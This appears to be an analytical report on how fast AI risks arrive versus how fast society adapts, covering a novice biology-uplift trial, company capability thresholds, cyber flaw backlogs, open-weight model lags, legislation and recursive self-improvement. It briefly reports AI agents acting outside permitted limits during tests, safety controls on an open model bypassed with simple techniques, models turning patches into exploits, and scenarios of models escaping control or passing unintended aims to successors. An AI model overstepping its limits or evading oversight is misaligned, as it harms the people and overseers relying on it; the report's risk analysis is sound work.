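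Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

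The main outcome was how many people completed three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of those without them (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The margin of error on the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but at the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

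There were signs that language models helped modestly. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group. More people in the language model group also reached the intermediate steps, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all tasks, the estimated improvement was 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. But a long procedure is limited by its hardest steps. If the advantage in growing cells had carried through the whole sequence and nothing else had changed, the overall success rate would have risen only from 6.6% to 8.2%.

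The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong materials and beginners couldn't spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The group included 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, as well as biosecurity experts and virologists. The table gives the median prediction for the share of participants who would complete all three tasks.

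| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were furthest off, even for the group without AI. They may have forgotten how hard their own craft is to learn.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The results were far below their expectations but barely changed their estimates, which suggests that beginners' laboratory skills were only part of what worried them.

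Their answers to a hypothetical question point the same way. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial gave higher success rates for people with AI. The median was 0.3% for a success rate of 5%, 0.7% for 25% and 1.3% for 50%. These answers lie close to a straight line:

risk (%) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate (%)

If no beginner ever succeeded, the line would still give a risk of 0.2%, so about two-thirds of the 0.3% would come from laboratory accidents, trained specialists and other sources. The forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. On this line, a success rate of 11% implies a risk of about 0.4% a year, an increase of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The line only summarises the forecasters' answers, since they never stated such a formula. Their expectation of slow improvement could also easily be wrong,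 because they had just seen AI do worse than they predicted.

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a test of virology knowledge where experts average 22%. The company also ran a 16-hour planning exercise in which biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, devised a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had biologists from other fields. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

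In that exercise, trained biologists produced a plan, so its result doesn't contradict the trial of beginners doing lab work. A weakness found in the trial also appeared in the same tests. Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users with expertise tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. AI may therefore help skilled people before it helps beginners, and a trial of beginners wouldn't show this.

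### Capability thresholds in company policies

Leading AI companies have safety policies that require stronger precautions when a model can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for research speed, but its biology and chemistry thresholds depend only on what a model can do. A model that took ten years to reach one of these thresholds would need the same precautions as one that took ten months.

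Anthropic has two of these thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the world's few leading specialists, whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

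In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It described the CB-1 decision as cautious, because it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the threshold. The decision means that Anthropic was no longer confident enough to rule out that a science graduate with Mythos 5.1 could build a weapon, but it does not establish that one could. Participants in the Active Site trial were roughly the sort of people CB-1 describes, and models from mid-2025 gave them little measurable help, but no comparable laboratory result supports the decision for the newer model.

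The CB-2 decision depends heavily on expert opinion. Biologists who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None gave it the top score, which is for insights matching those of a world-leading expert. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but objected that the judgement may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment. These objections are serious, and the test will matter more with each new model.

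Some tests are also so easy that they can't show where a threshold lies. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to suggest it might cross a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer separated strong models from one another.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company changes what it lets people use. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has filters that block risky biology and hacking requests, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Filters can also catch harmless requests. In the earlier Fable 5, many harmless health and biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that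 cut these switches by about 85%. As long as the filters work, the public can't use everything the model is capable of, but they give little protection once somebody releases an equally capable model for download.

### White-collar jobs

In a July 2026 Noahpinion post, Smith saw no significant disruption to employment, though he noted that people were staying in their jobs longer. But if workers keep their jobs and employers stop recruiting, graduates can struggle to find a first job even while overall employment looks healthy.

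Even a clear fall in hiring would be hard to attribute to AI. Economists can compare white-collar employment with its earlier trend, but a gap doesn't reveal its cause. If a workforce of 50 million grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than before, it would be about a million short of its earlier trend after four years. Higher interest rates or a correction after overhiring could be enough to cause that.

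The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is an unreliable measure of AI's effect on jobs. It could be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out jobs that employers decided not to advertise because of AI.

People don't necessarily lose their jobs when AI becomes better at their main task. Smith didn't expect many mathematicians to lose theirs, even though AI was solving problems they had failed to solve. Some have tenure, and someone would still have to teach, choose the problems and interpret the answers.

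Hiring could weaken even if AI stopped improving today, because many employers haven't yet worked out what existing models can do. thezvi complained that most people didn't know about coding agents and judged AI by failures they remembered from years ago.

thezvi listed mass unemployment among the dangers of AI more capable than today's. Agents at OpenAI were still reliable only on very short pieces of real research work. Employers can use such agents to hire fewer people, but they would struggle to run an office with no staff.

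### Why very capable systems can do little harm

In his July post, Smith wrote that general or even superhuman AI "is certainly here", yet people still drive to work, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck. US productivity growth was decent but not amazing. If a high level of capability were enough to transform society, more should have changed by then.

Smith discussed two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, which would mean the effects are delayed. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that trained people already forecast events like elections with close to the best possible accuracy, because chance plays such a large part in them.

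Diminishing returns to AI capability, if they occur, would limit some harms much more than others. An AI can try a cyberattack, see whether the code works and improve it. Taking control from governments would involve predicting how millions of people react, with few chances to practise. Diminishing returns are therefore a better reason to doubt an AI takeover than to doubt AI-assisted hacking.

Smith's observation is also stronger evidence about some harms than others. Productivity rises only when millions of people and firms change how they work, and a sharp fall in employment requires much the same. His evidence is therefore direct evidence against claims that AI has already upended the labour market. But an attack needs only one competent group, so unchanged daily life is weak evidence that AI is safe when people who want to cause harm use it.

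Attackers also need a motive. Cybercrime is profitable, and many criminals and government hackers would use a better tool. Mass killing with a disease offers no comparable reward, endangers the attacker and attracts very few people. AI can make each of them more likely to succeed without increasing their number. This may be why AI-assisted hacking has already harmed people, while the evidence of biological risk so far consists mainly of worrying test results.

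Physical work is another obstacle, and it would be greater in reality than in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But this barrier may not last. Smith argued that AI could learn unwritten craft knowledge by processing recordings of skilled people at work, which requires the capacity to process huge amounts of data but no increase in raw intelligence. He was thinking of glassmaking and metal refining, but if the same worked for laboratory skills, beginners could get much more help from AI even if its scores on biology tests didn't rise.

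### Applying the test to each harm

The table applies both versions of the test, one in which AI progress stops today and one in which it continues at the present rate for five more years. The last two columns are judgements based on the evidence so far, and those in the lower rows are much less certain than those in the upper rows.

| Harm | Has it occurred? | If progress stopped today | After five more years at today's rate |
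|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that AI made easier | Yes, on a limited scale | Would continue | Probably far more common |
| Unauthorised intrusions by AI agents | Yes, during tests | Could recur | Likely without better containment |
| Cyberattack that causes a national emergency | No | Possible | Plausible |
| Large fall in white-collar hiring because of AI | Not clearly | Some decline possible | Plausible |
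| Beginner makes a known biological weapon with AI's help | No | Possible but unlikely | Uncertain |
| AI helps develop a new biological weapon | No | Unlikely | Conjecture |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | No | Very unlikely | Conjecture |

A national cyber emergency is probably the closest of the harms that haven't happened yet. AI can already find serious flaws and attack undefended networks, but it can't yet do this reliably against varied systems that people are defending. A modest improvement could be enough, and at the current rate that may take months rather than years. A severe fall in hiring would require a similar gain in reliability across many kinds of office work.

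The next useful evidence on biology would come from repeating the laboratory trial with current models and adding a second group of people who already have some training. A large effect in either group would move biological weapons up the table. There is no comparable test for permanent loss of control. In the intrusions of 2026, AI agents acted outside their permitted limits for short periods, but nobody has shown how much more capable an agent would have to be before people could no longer stop it.

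## Whether defences and institutions can keep up

The danger of a steady rate of AI progress depends on the adaptation lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and the point at which defences, laws and institutions can cope with it. AI could improve at hacking very quickly without causing many more break-ins if software companies fixed every flaw on the day an AI found it and every customer installed the fix that night, but even slow progress would be dangerous if fixes took ten years to reach customers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls society's capacity to adapt "resilience" and treats adaptation as a complement to changing what AI models can do.

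### Two models of the backlog

The backlog is the gap between what AI can do and what society has adapted to. Suppose that adapting to each new level of AI takes 18 months and that people can work on several levels at the same time. Society is then always ready for the AI of 18 months ago. At 14 ECI points a year,

backlog = rate × adaptation lag = 14 × 1.5 = 21 points

The backlog stays at 21 points as long as the rate and the lag don't change. If the rate doubles, so does the backlog.

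Suppose instead that the same people have to do all the work and can adapt to only 10 points a year. AI gains 14 points a year, so the backlog grows by 4 points every year even if progress doesn't accelerate. The same capacity would have been more than enough before September 2024, when the ECI was rising by about 6 points a year. A single past increase in the rate can therefore start a backlog that grows for as long as the new rate lasts.

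The table starts both models with a backlog of 21 points and shows what happens at today's rate and at twice that rate.

| Years from now | Fixed lag, 14 points a year | Limited capacity, 14 points a year | Fixed lag, 28 points a year | Limited capacity, 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 21 | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| 3 | 21 | 33 | 42 | 75 |
| 5 | 21 | 41 | 42 | 111 |

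When capacity is limited, the wait also gets longer, because people have to clear the backlog before they get to a new capability. At 14 points a year, the wait grows from 2.1 years at the start of the table to 4.1 years at the end.

The 18 months and the 10 points are only illustrations. Nobody has measured adaptation in ECI points. Adaptation is also uneven, because some capability gains need no response and others need years of work.

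Waiting times are better evidence of limited capacity than a growing backlog, which can occur even when capacity isn't limited. If every fix takes 18 months, the backlog grows for 18 months after the rate of reports doubles, then levels off. If fixes take longer as reports pile up, the people making them have run out of capacity, whereas a constant time means the work is running in parallel.

### Thousands of flaws at once

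In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the rest were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows for a fix. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes.

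In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months and counted 26,153 findings. Only about 2,500 had reached a maintainer, and 202 were listed as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. A person has to check each finding before Anthropic reports it, a step Anthropic calls the bottleneck. At about 500 reports a month, reporting the remaining 23,600 findings would take almost four years.

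That looks very much like limited capacity, though the queue is less alarming than its length suggests. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures for another reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

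Companies that fix their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as two versions earlier. Customers of an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations produced more fixes when more flaws were found, as the fixed-lag model assumes.

Each model therefore seems to fit part of the software industry, but the parts depend on each other because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code. A well-staffed company can fix its own flaws in weeks and still be waiting for a volunteer to fix a component it uses.

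### The adaptation buffer

Defenders usually have some time to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears, because attackers can't use it yet. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". She argues that a dangerous capability appears first in a few expensive models that companies control. The cost of matching those models then falls quickly, until almost anyone can have the same capability.

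Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks of uranium. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned land. Governments can therefore hope to restrict the most advanced AI at any given time, but they can't keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for long.

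The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Better testing can lengthen it by helping people foresee the capability earlier, and developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release. Toner supports both but thinks the main task is to use the time to strengthen defences.

If the buffer is longer than the adaptation lag, the defences are ready in time. Otherwise there is a period of exposure:

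exposure = adaptation lag − buffer

With an 18-month lag and a six-month buffer, each new capability would be dangerous for a year. Faster progress would not change that period if the lag and the buffer stayed the same in months, but more dangerous capability would have accumulated at any one time. Doubling today's rate would raise the amount from 14 ECI points to 28.

Toner didn't claim the strategy would always work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she doubted society would cope. A new technique could also make models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer.

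### How long the buffer is

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. For each open model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka looks up when a closed model first matched its score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives a lag of 64 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. By December 3, 2026, it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Most of the other open models he tracked were two to six months behind at release.

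Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average lag of three months for October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, or 8 ECI points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. How worrying a lag in months looks can depend on how recently the frontier jumped, so the gap in points is also useful.

These figures may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The best open models also need a lot of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier version, uses at least 64 specialised chips. A criminal can't run that model at home, but can rent access to it.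 In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. Tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, gave somewhat shorter lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the model matched a closed model released four months earlier. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

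Open models trail closed ones by about six months, which is not much time at the current rate of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated the lag on hacking tasks at 5.7 months. The firm also found that the length of such tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag is therefore about one doubling, so when attackers can download a model that handles three-hour tasks, the best closed models handle tasks of about six hours.

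The buffer for Mythos Preview's hacking ability lasted less than five months. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and delayed the download for two weeks to strengthen safety controls. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

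Z.ai's safety controls didn't extend the buffer by much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI met no refusals when it had GLM-5.3 build attacks.

No disaster followed immediately. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a month after the release that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from April. A surge of newly disclosed software flaws followed, including the PHP flaws in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but was nervous about it. He expects an expensive and turbulent period that people will muddle through. When a buffer ends, more people can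 carry out attacks, but they still need time to organise them, so two months is too short to judge by.

### Falling prices

A capability can be downloadable but still too expensive to use at scale. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's estimate that a million tokens of GPT-4-level output cost about $20 three years ago and cost $0.40 now. The price fell 50-fold, or about 3.7-fold a year.

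In at least one comparison, the cost of hacking has fallen faster than that. AISI compared two models with similar hacking ability on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker can now attack about 45 targets for the money one used to cost, so small organisations that weren't worth an expert's time become worth attacking.

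### Patches take days or weeks

A fix for a software flaw protects only those who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. Companies have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and they often have to shut something down to install it.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from the fix to an attack used to take rare expertise, which gave some protection to organisations that were slow to install fixes. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, and it built eight complete attacks, each in under six hours.

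Open-weight models can now do something similar. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. For each of six successive versions, the model built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. After more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took the model less than two days to build, while Firefox updates its users weekly.

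For the most recent versions, the model relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired, as well as the published fixes. About $100,000 spent on similar attacks against Chrome produced nothing. Still, the attack took two days and the update took a week, and anyone can already download the model. Attackers can therefore strike before the update arrives even if AI doesn't improve, and further progress would make defence harder.

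Mozilla can respond by keeping fixes private until it is ready to ship them or by shipping them sooner. Either change could take weeks rather than years. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment has fewer options.

### Laws take years

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who did much to establish the term, attributes the problem both to the many laws written on the assumption that technology would stay roughly the same and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to act.

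The table shows how long recent AI laws took to go from proposal to taking effect, and how much the ECI would rise in that time at today's rate.

| Law | Proposed | Takes effect | Time | ECI points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 14 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 26 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 74 |
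| SAFE AI Act, a draft US federal law | Not yet introduced | 18 months after passage, for most measures | At least 18 months | At least 21 |

The EU's actual gap was smaller than 74 points because AI progressed more slowly for most of that period, but the EU case still shows the pacing problem most clearly. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 barely covered general-purpose models and had no rules for them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add those rules.

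In December 2026, the news site Transformer reported that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed the bill that month, most of it would have started in mid-2028. At the latest pace METR has measured, the time horizon of AI models doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

These delays need not recur with every new level of AI, though. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and the RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours. Because these laws set procedures, their duties apply to each new model without a new law, whereas a law that lists particular dangers needs an amendment whenever a new danger appears. However, no procedure can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

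### The case that diffusion leaves time

The strongest opposition to this comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI affects the world through its use, which spreads slowly however fast the technology improves. Companies must turn a model into a product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. If each step takes years, harms will arrive as slowly as benefits, and people can see them coming and respond.

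Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Safety is a large part of the reason, because complicated systems fail in ways that tests don't reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

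They also argued that common figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Some learning also can't be hurried: self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could let them drive in harder conditions only after the cars had proved safe in easier ones.

On this view, the rate of AI progress and whether it accelerates both matter much less than this report's question implies. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

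The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. Hospitals had been slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, which they could do without going through a purchasing committee. A general-purpose assistant that works in plain language fits into most jobs without much reorganisation.

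The group also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than other adopters. AI companies face little regulation and can use their own models at once. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently those systems learned from experience. Future AI may learn more efficiently.

The most important disagreement is that the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years to produce AI so capable that today's obstacles stop mattering. That part of the reply depends on acceleration, so anyone who doubts recursive self-improvement can set it aside. The points about bold users and powerful adopters apply even if AI progress continues at a steady rate.

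### Many adopters or few

The argument about diffusion works best for harms that need many adopters. Mass unemployment would require a large share of employers to reorganise their work, which takes time even if their staff already use AI every day. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan, for example, hasn't replaced anyone. If 1% of employers had reorganised and the share doubled every year, it would take more than four years to reach 20%, and employment figures would show the trend before then.

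The delay may shrink, however. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) pointed out that organisations adopt a new generation of AI much faster once they have the technical systems in place and people are used to it. Connecting AI to a company's records, permissions and routines is slow, but after that the company can switch to a better model in an afternoon. A firm that spent three years preparing for a mediocre assistant could then receive several years of AI progress at once, so slow diffusion would have delayed the effect on jobs but made it more sudden.

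Leicht worried most about a pause in AI progress followed by a burst, because politicians would lose interest during the pause. He thought a steady pace might give the public and policymakers enough time to adjust, but he wrote this when the ECI was rising less than half as fast as it has since.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that cyberattacks are different because attackers don't have to go through an organisation's slow process of adopting AI. They treat misuse separately from jobs, and rely on resilience rather than slow diffusion to address it.

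Slow diffusion supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of employment, but it makes cyberattacks more dangerous. Schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies have to adopt new tools to defend themselves. If they take years to change how they work while criminals take weeks, the obstacles that protect people's jobs also lengthen the adaptation lag in security.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument from history. Security researchers have long had automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. The tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders know their own systems better and had the money to use them. They admit that such transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

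They also argue that trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation delays their spread by only a few months and relies on a single barrier that one technical breakthrough could remove. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning to prepare. The measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones support this.

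But time to respond helps only if somebody uses it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at all three, and they call its record on resilience so far underwhelming. Their case is convincing as advice to governments, but much less convincing as a prediction that governments will act in time.

### When defenders use AI too

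The limited-capacity model assumed that society could adapt to 10 points a year indefinitely. AI can increase that capacity, as it did when Mozilla and others fixed far more flaws than before. Suppose capacity starts at 10 points a year and grows by 2 each year, while AI keeps gaining 14. After t years,

backlog = 21 + 4t − t²

The backlog peaks at 25 points after two years, returns to 21 after four and then keeps shrinking. So if defenders start out too slow, defences must accelerate even if AI progress stays steady.

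Defenders have some advantages. They can get the best closed models months before attackers have an equivalent, and they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. That seems plausible for browsers and cloud services, whose owners can update them for everyone. It seems less plausible for old equipment that nobody maintains, because someone still has to install the patches that AI writes.

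Biological defences depend even more on physical work. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, developing broad vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. AI may help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help beginners make known pathogens. The Active Site trial suggests that this capability was further off than she assumed, which would mean more time to prepare. But once closed models have the capability, the buffer could still end quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking, and that it refused none of the risky biology tasks.

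Toner doesn't extend the argument to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. An adaptation buffer also depends on a capability being less dangerous while only a few careful companies have it. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the first company to build such a model is already exposed, and the months before anyone else can download it give no protection.

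## What acceleration would add

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but not to use them yet, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Faster progress would bring most of the harms considered so far sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, but the signatories were worried about losing control of the research itself.

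### How the self-improvement loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour. This labour raises the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. More effort produces an even more capable model.

Some of the gain disappears at the second step, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study of time horizons, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

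speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Here 1 stands for the old speed of labour and the old amount of computing power. If labour becomes twice as fast and computing power doesn't change, research becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast.

At the third step, the easy discoveries run out, so each further gain takes more research than the last. The loop keeps accelerating only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and each doubling of AI's abilities doubles the speed of research labour. Research as a whole then goes 1.46 times as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling comes sooner only if it takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

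| Research each doubling takes, compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 9.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.46 times as much | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 times as much | 14.8 months | 27 months |

The top row shows an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, progress slows unless companies keep adding computing power. The assumptions in the two rows are not very far apart, and nobody knows the true figure well enough to choose between them.

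Progress can speed up before AI does all the research. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility. Davidson expects AI to improve much faster once it has automated AI research, even if the resulting feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating.

### Less time to notice and to check

Suppose the first clear sign of a dangerous ability appears 14 ECI points before the ability itself. At today's rate of progress, people would have a year to respond. At twice that rate they would have six months, and at ten times that rate about five weeks.

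Acceleration would also widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones the public can see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a statement by Amodei that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. At today's rate, models improve by about 5 ECI points in four months. At ten times that rate, they would improve by 47 points, almost the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Governments would be preparing for models that companies had already far surpassed internally.

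Outside checks take time too. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and a company moving at twice the old rate makes about five months' worth of progress in that time. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the speed-up keeps growing, and two years' worth of progress takes six months, then three, then six weeks. At that last rate, Anthropic would make more than three and a half years' worth of progress during a study of that length.

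These checks matter more when a model is going to build its successor. A developer can repair a flaw in an ordinary product once customers complain, but a model with aims its developer didn't intend could pass them on to the next model, which would do even more of the research. thezvi thinks the work of automated researchers would probably drift further from what people want with each cycle. With only a few weeks between models, a company might miss problems that it could have caught in a year.

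### The case for an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

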